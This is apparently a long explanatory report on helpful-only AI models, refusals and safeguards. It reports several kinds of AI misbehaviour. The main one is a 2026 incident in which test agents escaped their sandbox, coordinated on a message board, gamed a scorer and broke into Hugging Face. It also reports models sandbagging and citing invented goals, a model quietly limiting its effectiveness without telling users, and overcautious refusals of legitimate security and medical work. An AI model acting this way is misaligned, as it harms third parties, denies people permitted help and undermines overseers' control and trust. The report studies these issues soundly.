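Nobody has published how most of these models were made helpful-only, so the researchers trained their own to look for the cause of their faults. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, plus mathematics problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models had most of the same faults. They showed some misalignment, which generally grew as training went on, and they were sycophantic, hard to steer and very often expressed regret when asked about their answers. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, the models did not become seriously misaligned and still complied with few harmful requests, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the misalignment. Harmful examples from some sources produced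 more misalignment than those from others.

Starting from a base model, before any refusal training, does not reliably produce a model that never refuses. The researchers trained open base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics, and some of the resulting models still often refused harmful requests, perhaps because the base models had been trained on a great deal of text by and about polite AI assistants. Training base models to comply with harmful requests also often produced more misalignment than giving the same training to a finished assistant.

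The most effective repair was to train the model's character as well as its habit of complying. The researchers wrote a constitution, a document describing how a good helpful-only model should behave, and added conversations about it to the training. In another version, they also added invented documents based on the constitution. Both versions still complied with harmful requests at a high rate. They gave fewer misaligned answers, disowned their answers less often, and were better at obeying a system prompt that told them to refuse. The Qwen versions also became less censored.

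To check whether the misalignment was merely hidden, the researchers gave the models harmful requests and then asked questions designed to reveal power-seeking. The models trained on invented documents showed a small increase in misalignment but remained much less misaligned than other helpful-only models. Informal searches for a hidden trigger found nothing consistent.

The repaired models still often validated delusions, despite training intended to stop it, and behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first. Those trained on the invented documents sandbagged more than ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones. Occasionally they did so when nobody had given them a goal, and cited an imaginary one in their reasoning, such as getting deployed. Training on these documents therefore produced the most consistent character but the least trustworthy test scores, so a laboratory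 might reasonably want one helpful-only model for research conversations and another for measuring capabilities.

### Why such a model may sell badly

Danger may not be the only reason laboratories keep helpful-only models back, because the June study gives some reason to doubt that customers would want them. A company that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model usually sets its own rules in the system prompt, and most of the existing helpful-only models did not follow the rule that matters most for safety. A tool that agrees with a deluded customer is also a problem for the company, including a legal risk.

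Helpful-only models also express less sympathy. In one test, a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something else. Ordinary models nearly always expressed sympathy as well as answering, while many helpful-only models just answered the question. A system prompt asking for compassion partly restored the sympathy.

Customers who complain about refusals generally want fewer of them in their own line of work. A malware analyst has no use for a model that will also help with blackmail, and the analyst's employer may object strongly to one. A permissive model serves such customers better than a helpful-only one, and the developer can keep the rest of the model's training intact. The constitution experiments suggest that a determined developer could make a helpful-only model pleasant enough to sell, but only by specifying most of the good behaviour piece by piece, which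 is much of the work of building an ordinary assistant.

### Jinx and access for outside researchers

In 2025 Zhao and Dong released Jinx, a set of helpful-only versions of ten open-weight models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. They thought researchers outside the big laboratories were missing an essential tool. Those laboratories use helpful-only models to study deception and misalignment, and outside researchers can't easily repeat or check the studies without similar models.

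On 100 harmful requests, refusals fell to between 0 and 3 percent in every model. Zhao and Dong call the loss of general ability minor. That is fair for the largest Qwen model and rather generous for the smaller ones, as these scores (in percent) show:

| Model | Refusals, before and after | Following instructions | Graduate-level science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 96 → 0 | 74.6 → 76.0 | 76.5 → 71.8 | 94.2 → 93.8 |
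| Qwen3 32B | 89 → 0 | 70.9 → 70.0 | 66.9 → 62.6 | 87.1 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84 → 0 | 71.1 → 68.6 | 57.6 → 51.5 | 75.0 → 63.3 |

The mathematics test has only 64 problems, so its figures are rough, but the 8-billion-weight model lost ground on all three tests of ability.

A user could not have predicted the talk of world domination from any of these tests. The 32-billion-weight Jinx, which did so badly in the June study, has benchmark scores like those of a slightly weaker Qwen. The June study also weakens Zhao and Dong's case for Jinx as a baseline that shows a model's "authentic behavior" without safety constraints, because it suggests that a helpful-only model's answers depend heavily on the method used to train it not to refuse. Jinx is still useful for showing what one such method does to Qwen, but Qwen may have no authentic behavior for it to show.

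Other researchers could find Jinx's faults because its makers had published it, so that criticism doesn't undermine the case for access. Zhao and Dong are less convincing about risk. They called Jinx a "laboratory toy" and wrote that open-weight models were not yet capable enough to pose significant risks. They also said that nobody should deploy it in a product or give end users access to it, but people who publish weights can't enforce such a condition. Their argument about capability will stop holding as models improve, and they promised to keep updating the series with more advanced ones.

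Supervised access is the obvious alternative to publishing a helpful-only model. The June study examined three helpful-only Claude models without anyone publishing their weights. However, the laboratory chooses who gets access, and researchers who hope to be invited back may be reluctant to embarrass it. Publishing a shared helpful-only version of a weak model probably adds little risk, because anyone competent can remove the refusals for a few dollars, but this is much harder to claim for the strongest models.

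### Would a thief gain anything from a helpful-only copy?

A laboratory that stores a helpful-only version of its best model gives thieves something new to steal. One reply is that this hardly matters, because a thief could make the same thing from the ordinary model. Written out, the argument is:

- Someone who steals the ordinary weights can remove the refusals.
- Doing so costs the thief little time, skill or quality.
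- The helpful-only copy contains no dangerous knowledge that the ordinary model lacks, and is no easier to steal.
- So storing it adds little to the danger from theft.

Experiments on open-weight models strongly support the claim that someone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals. Anthropic plans on much the same assumption. Its February 2026 Risk Report considers one thief who runs the model privately without safeguards, and another who circulates a version without safeguards for others to use. In both cases, the stolen model would run without the classifiers from the start.

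Skill is unlikely to be much of an obstacle to removing a stolen model's refusals. The weights of a leading model run to several terabytes, and anyone who can get them out of a guarded network and assemble the hardware to run them can probably manage some retraining, or find someone who can. A thief who plans to share the model needs to retrain it only once. Anthropic expects a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon to need dozens of exchanges over weeks or months, so the few days saved by stealing a helpful-only model would change little. Those days could matter more in a cyberattack, where the thief may want to act before the victim notices the theft.

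It is harder to judge how much better a stolen helpful-only model would be than an ordinary model whose refusals the thief had removed. Removing refusals hastily might lower the model's score on difficult science questions by several points and leave it prone to flattery or strange outbursts. A criminal would hardly mind if the model expressed regret or seemed cold, but would mind bad advice. A well-made helpful-only model would avoid these problems, but the laboratories' versions have faults of their own, and a thief who took the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 would still have had refusals to remove.

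If a developer filters its product's training data, the product may lack knowledge that an unfiltered helpful-only model has. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a filtered model can lack dangerous biological knowledge altogether, and that restoring it takes extensive further training. A developer that sold the filtered model and kept an unfiltered, helpful-only one for testing would be storing something far more valuable to a thief than the product.

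Whether an extra, helpful-only copy is easier to steal than the original depends on how the laboratory secures it. Anthropic gives models derived from another the same protection level as the original. For its most protected weights, a second employee must approve access, and limits on outgoing data make copying terabytes slow and easy to notice. The extra risk should be small if a laboratory applies the same controls to every research snapshot, but that no longer follows if someone moves a snapshot to a less secure machine for a test.

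Anthropic says that these defences are not meant to stop state-backed attackers or "sophisticated insiders", by which it means people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Those thieves would also find it easiest to remove refusals. The argument is therefore strongest for the thieves most likely to succeed, provided that both copies contain the same knowledge.

### People who never touch the weights

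A helpful-only model can be misused without being stolen. An employee or contractor who can only send messages to a model can't edit it to remove its refusals, but with access to a helpful-only version, they could get help that the standard model would refuse.

Such access can spread beyond a laboratory's own staff, as it did at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced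 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

In a second case, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking harmful biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day, and nobody took any model weights. Both cases involved missing classifiers. A helpful-only model connected in the same way would have lacked both classifiers and trained refusals. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that the discovery about the contractors makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

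Monitoring is the main defence against this kind of misuse, and in early 2026 it mostly covered the models' behaviour. Anthropic had a program check at least a tenth of most employees' work with Claude Code for signs of misbehaviour by the model. The company now plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and search them for worrying behaviour by people as well. thezvi judges that Anthropic is not close to completing the set of security measures that includes these logs.

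Logs deter junior staff more than they deter the people who control the logs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) addresses the risk from a few leaders who have sole use of a very powerful system. People who want to seize power illegally have always needed many helpers, some of whom may refuse. AI models could replace those helpers, and a helpful-only model would do the work without objecting.

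Insiders could use a helpful-only model to threaten a government only if it were far more capable than everyone else's models. Anthropic keeps a model for internal use, known as Model 2, but it is only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The gap is about a month of progress on the company's own capability index, though thezvi suspects that this is an underestimate. That lead is short, but it could grow if AI begins to speed up AI research a great deal. To reduce the risk, a laboratory could require two people from different parts of the company to approve any use of its strongest helpful-only model, and let an outside body read the logs. It could also keep a few refusals in place for everyday internal work, including refusals to help anyone seize power, and reserve the fully compliant version for supervised tests.

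## The July 2026 test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well models with reduced refusals could hack, and the models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the break-in, the commercial AI models they first tried refused much of the work because it looked like an attack.

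### From a missing file to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives a model a program with a known weakness, and the model must turn the weakness into a working attack and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous security work. OpenAI (2026) described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals". One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released to the public that month. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools.

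The trouble started two months earlier, during training, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. It tried to get around the block and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note asking for a missing file in a software store the agents shared. Others found such notes and wrote their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this, but the leaders who handled the later security incident did not understand its significance.

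On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it could continue. By 4 July, agents had taken administrator control of the software store and overloaded it until it failed. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaw it had found and restarted its security tests on 7 July.

A day later, agents were online again through a different flaw and had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, ran commands on dozens of its servers, read some private data and copied four private code repositories. They also misused a few accounts on other services and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

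Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI found out only after an alert on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its own research systems. Its staff connected the two events the next day, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July. It said its customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI also let in two outside investigators from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and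 the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How much the missing refusals mattered

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the activity. It checked several of them afterwards, along with its system for monitoring models' written reasoning. Only the classifiers block requests. The last column is a judgement about whether each safeguard could have stayed on without defeating the purpose of the test.

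| Safeguard | What OpenAI found afterwards | Could it have run during the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for dangerous security work | They would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe | Not if they blocked what they flagged |
| The system prompt and software around a product | They could cut attempts to compromise outside systems to under 1 percent of the rate in a test set-up | Probably, though scores might have fallen |
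| A second model that reviews risky actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run checked | Probably, if it allowed the attacks that the test called for |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | It would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in | Yes, because it only watches |

The classifiers would have prevented the break-in mostly by blocking the test itself, including the authorised work, because ExploitGym's tasks require a model to attack software. OpenAI's check does not show that a classifier could have let the tasks run and stopped only the activity that reached Hugging Face.

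Trained refusals would not obviously have helped either, because models refuse requests, and nobody asked these models to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions were to use one particular weakness in each program. They lacked a firm habit of staying within the task, which a model can lack even if it refuses a stranger's request for malware.

Some agents declined to join in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one that looked at the message board and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another hesitated to attack an outside company but carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO". But Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined it. Agents realised that the activity was out of scope and unethical, but they were inclined to help their peers and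 thought the board's research into cheating would be useful.

OpenAI attributes the incident to misaligned models, which pursued hard tasks in ways their developers had not intended, and to weak infrastructure that let them do so. The events of May support this explanation. The first agent to look for a way around the internet block was filling in a spreadsheet, so the behaviour did not depend on a security test. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the computers around them for shortcuts.

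ExploitGym then gave these agents tasks that may have no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to find and use the board.

The agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had not earned. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents were after the test's solutions. Its August account is closer to the investigators' view and confirms that its scorer made no such check.

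OpenAI first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, according to its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September. The company now attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

The outside investigators support part of this account. They reported that neither model was helpful-only, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was the publicly deployed model with its cyber classifiers deliberately turned off. OpenAI's July post describes no retraining to make the models comply, though its phrase "reduced cyber refusals" may suggest more than turning off classifiers. The incident is therefore weak evidence about helpful-only models.

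Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would have worked. Their agreement with the company excluded that question and the company's infrastructure fixes. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and they could not run the research model themselves. To review about 1,300 transcripts in six days, they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

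The claim that ordinary safeguards would have caught the agents rests on OpenAI's own experiments, some of them preliminary, and the company has an obvious interest in reassuring customers. It also tuned its monitors after the event to recognise this kind of behaviour, so they probably did better in the retrospective experiments than they would have done live. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and in June the on-call staff received an alert but let the test continue.

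On this evidence, reduced refusals made the test possible but contributed little to the break-in. OpenAI's larger mistake was to leave out monitoring that it could have added without affecting the scores.

### How OpenAI changed its internal tests

OpenAI still runs its security tests without blocking classifiers, but it now requires high-risk tests to run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls, with no direct or indirect route to the live internet. It also requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning.

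The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the people who let the June run continue would have had to show that it was harmless. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It has extended its alignment tests to models that only its own researchers use. This matters because the research model did most of the damage, and a company that mainly checks its products could easily miss such a model.

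None of this fully protects tests that other people run. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two more cases in which its models, with lowered safeguards, went beyond the limits of an outside test. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, which had live internet access, two of the 19 unauthorised events involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other test, the security company Irregular had told the models they were offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, so a model broke into a real website. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on internet access, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers.

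### The models that refused to help Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI, which it uses to sort through security data. Its staff then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 actions to determine what the intruder had done. They wanted AI models to analyse the log, which meant sending the models large amounts of real attack code.

The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first would not analyze the attack. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face did not name the models at first. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". noze's *Hugging Face publishes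 the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the guardrails treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the intruder's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, within the company.

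GLM-5.2 is an ordinary open-weight model, not an uncensored copy. Its trained refusals may be weaker than Claude's on this subject, or the only difference may be that no separate classifier screened the requests. "Guardrails" could mean trained refusals or a classifier, so it is unclear from this case which of them Anthropic would have had to relax.

Several people took the episode as proof that American models refuse too much. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who argued that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag their accounts during an incident. The argument is reasonable, though Delangue has an interest in it because his business depends on open models. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, went further and saw "no reason to limit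 American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue".

Sacks's argument is stronger for reading attack logs than for carrying out attacks. If anyone can download a model that reads the logs well, another model's refusal to read them protects very little. But GLM-5.2's success at reading logs is not evidence that it matches the best American models at carrying out attacks. Hugging Face was more cautious than its defenders, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. That is good advice for companies with the hardware and staff to follow it, but many small companies have neither.

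Critics said in July that Fable's guardrails on security tasks were too strict, but Anthropic also had reason to fear criticism that they were too weak. In June, Forlini recounts, the Trump administration had used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got past those guardrails.

By 21 July, OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which gives vetted security teams a less restricted service. The access came after Hugging Face had contained the incident, though it could help with the next one. The access also could not change how Claude responded, because Anthropic decides that. A company that wants to avoid refusals in an emergency may therefore need advance approval from several developers, or an open-weight model that needs no approval.

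### Who paid for each decision

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. OpenAI could run a powerful model with few restrictions, while Hugging Face, which that model attacked, couldn't get a commercial model to read the evidence of the attack.

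In both cases the developer got most of the benefit, and Hugging Face suffered harm it had not agreed to. OpenAI reduced refusals to get an accurate measurement, and Hugging Face had to clean up its servers. Anthropic's guardrails lowered the risk that a customer would use Claude in an attack, but they also cost Hugging Face time. A developer that considers only its own interests could therefore be too relaxed about tests in its laboratory and too strict with the public. Developers are tempted to be strict because an attack that uses their model gets news coverage, whereas a defender who gets a refusal usually goes elsewhere.

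OpenAI did pay a good deal for its test in the end. The costs it reported include:

- It deactivated and encrypted the research model, cut researchers off from it, and stopped work on models derived from it.
- It tightened controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity".
- It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment.
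- As of 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI described this as a significant cost and delay to its frontier research but gave no monetary figure. It tightened its safeguards both because of the incident and to prepare for the abilities of its next model, Astra. Losing a research model and weeks of training is expensive, which gives the company a selfish reason to contain the next test properly.

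### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Regulators may add to those costs. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Walker (2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Curi (2026) reported on 15 October, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the agency had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents.

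Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises what a person familiar with the matter told the news site Axios about these demands. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make senior executives testify about their products.

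Axios linked the inquiry to a run of AI safety incidents, which does not show that the July test caused it. The test also fits poorly under consumer protection law, since the main victim was another company and OpenAI reported no harm to its customers' data. The request for marketing material suggests that the agency could compare what developers tell the public about their safeguards with how they run their models internally, where some of those safeguards are off.

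## What refusals cost developers: Claude Fable 5 and security researchers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. Almost immediately, users complained that it refused to read a blog post, review code or handle the word "cancer". Anthropic had expected such complaints because it had knowingly made the safeguards too strict so that it could release the model sooner. The following months give some idea of how unnecessary refusals harm a developer, and when it might be sensible to accept that harm.

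### What Fable 5 blocked at launch

Classifiers blocked requests, rather than the model's own trained refusals. According to Anthropic's launch post, they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier blocked a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead (Anthropic calls this a fallback), and the user saw a notice.

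In biology and chemistry, Anthropic sent most requests to Opus 4.8, barely trying to separate safe ones from dangerous ones. In cybersecurity, it aimed the classifiers at offensive work, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, but they also caught many other requests. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, told followers online that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", as Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security start-up, found that a request for secure code counted as security work and triggered the switch to Opus. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* lists bug reports about blocked requests involving a security architect's résumé and laboratory management software. It also quotes the immunologist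 Derya Unutmaz, who complained about how Fable handled the word "cancer".

Suiche guessed that the classifiers were looking for keywords. Another possible explanation is that they check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a harmless question about a blog post could trigger a block if the post described an attack.

Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure is a share of sessions, not users, and includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. It also covers everyone, including people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet. Virologists and malware analysts presumably triggered the classifiers far more often, but Anthropic gave no separate rate for them in its launch post.

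### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic first changed a hidden safeguard. According to Fable's system card, the model would limit its effectiveness on some requests about developing advanced AI models and would not tell the user. Willison (2026) noted on 11 June that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make these fallbacks visible too.

The next change made Fable stricter. Anthropic had suspended the model in June, after the US government imposed its export controls. The government was the only one of Anthropic's two sets of critics that could take the product off the market. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Fable returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity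 classifier, which Anthropic admitted would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Fable's biology classifier became less restrictive in August, after Anthropic rewrote the rules for what it should catch, asked experts to comment, and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Fable could now help people understand their symptoms and lab results, and could support doctors with more clinical tasks. It still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5.

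Most of those limits remain. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2, tells security users to expect "high fallback rates" even though the models can assist with routine work. It advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. It also says that Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model writes anything, to discourage organised attempts to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic does this for biology, distillation and AI development, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. Cybersecurity is not on that list, which suggests that its classifier still has a higher false positive rate.

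### Do refusals drive users away?

People dislike refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, used them to train a program to recognise refusals, and ran it on 49,938 pairs of answers. The program distinguished ethical refusals ("I cannot help with hacking") from technical ones ("I have no access to live prices") with 88 percent accuracy on answers not used in training.

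| Type of answer | Share of votes won, all pairs | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | n/a |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Users were more forgiving of refusals when the prompt was highly sensitive, for example when it involved illegal activity, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked. But a lost vote does not necessarily mean a lost customer, because someone who has just seen another model answer the question can easily compare the two responses, while a person using only one model cannot.

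Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to measuring lost use. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev treated this variation as a natural experiment and used large public chat logs to check whether users sent another message after the first reply. The study covered 15 models, some in two sets of conversations. Of the 19 resulting combinations, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate.

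In seven of the 13 models, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it shrank to 13.4 and then 9.8 points in two later versions.

People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does, so a developer that compares refused and answered conversations in its own logs could easily overestimate how many users leave because of refusals. For one model, Koala, that comparison gives a gap of 21 points, while the matched comparison gives about 3 points and no clear effect. A developer could also make the opposite mistake. In one set of conversations, GPT-3.5 users seemed to write more after a refusal, but 78 percent of their non-empty messages repeated or escalated the request the model had just refused.

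These models are old, and the logs come from research-oriented sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev measured only whether a conversation continued, not whether anyone cancelled a subscription. A paying company that has built its software around Claude can't leave as easily as a visitor to a free website, but Anthropic would lose more revenue if it did.

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, to build a statistical model of how people choose between AI models. It found that strict refusals by proprietary models let lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to refuse the same things, proprietary developers would probably gain market share. A company that refuses more than its rivals therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want rules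 that bind everyone.

The harm a refusal does to a developer also depends on how the model declines. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of 480 people, Zheng, Hu and colleagues found that giving general information without actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Anthropic's fallback to Opus is a different compromise but probably helps for a similar reason, since the user at least gets an answer.

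### How often models refuse legitimate security work

For security work, the best measurement comes from a contest. In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 prompts that the students sent to AI models while defending their systems. All of this work was authorised, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2 percent of the time, but the rate varied a great deal by task:

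- system hardening, or making a computer more difficult to attack: 43.8 percent
- malware analysis: 34.3 percent
- looking for vulnerabilities: 22.7 percent
- responding to an attack: 18.9 percent
- reading logs: no refusals

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent. All three models date from 2024, and the students were not professionals, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a working analyst is refused today. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, generic advice as refusal, though it may still be of some use.

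The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of other prompts. A program given only whether a prompt contained such words or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals little better than guessing, while one given a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning did well. The models seem to have learned to recognise a general category of dangerous-sounding requests, which includes a lot of defensive work, rather than to filter by keyword as Suiche suspected Fable did.

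When students' prompts included a phrase identifying them as defenders, such as "I'm on the blue team," the refusal rate was 21.8 percent, compared with 11.6 percent without one. Attackers often make the same claim, so a model may have learned to treat it as suspicious. The researchers then reworded refused prompts to remove the claim, and the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Some of this drop could be chance, because a model may answer a prompt it previously refused, as happened in the logs Kireyev used.

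### The security researchers' case

By July, the complaints had shifted from blocked blog posts to inconsistent answers. Some security professionals said the inconsistency persisted even after Anthropic or OpenAI had verified them. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes how the same request could get a full answer, a cut-down one or a refusal on different days. Researchers then spend their time rewording prompts instead of studying code.

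Their second argument is that exploiting a flaw can be part of defending against it. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, pointed out that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A suspected flaw may be impossible to reach in practice, or may matter only in a rare configuration. The software's maker can use a working attack, run under controlled conditions, to judge how urgent the repair is and later to check whether it worked. If so, a classifier that allows "finding flaws" but not "exploiting them" blocks part of ordinary defensive work.

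Some researchers have moved to models they can run themselves. Chris Thompson, who heads the company RemoteThreat, said that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as the GLM family, which Hugging Face turned to in July. Researchers also use local models to keep their findings confidential, and Anthropic would not win that work back by loosening a classifier. An unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and sending it to an outside company risks a leak. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, said that his colleagues mostly use leading hosted models for reverse engineering but prefer local ones for finding and exploiting flaws, so that the material stays in-house.

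In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026), of Cisco's security research group Talos, uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when guardrails meant for the general public block their work. Attackers don't lose this time, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco also thinks that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders now get less in return for accepting the restrictions. He advises defenders to measure how often their model refuses and to keep another one ready.

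Bianco works for a company that sells security products, and the article is partly an argument for spending more on defensive AI. It gives no refusal rates of its own. It also says switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, though Hugging Face stressed how quickly the analysis went after the switch. The advice to measure refusals is still sound, and following it would produce the figures this debate lacks.

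Complaints continued into late autumn. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer was responsible for. Claude found a simple oversight with a one-line fix, but the safeguards then interrupted the work. The engineer knew about the verification scheme but objected to waiting several business days and handing over an identity document, only to risk being turned down. For such a small fix, applying for verification may be more trouble than the refusal itself.

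### The developers' reply

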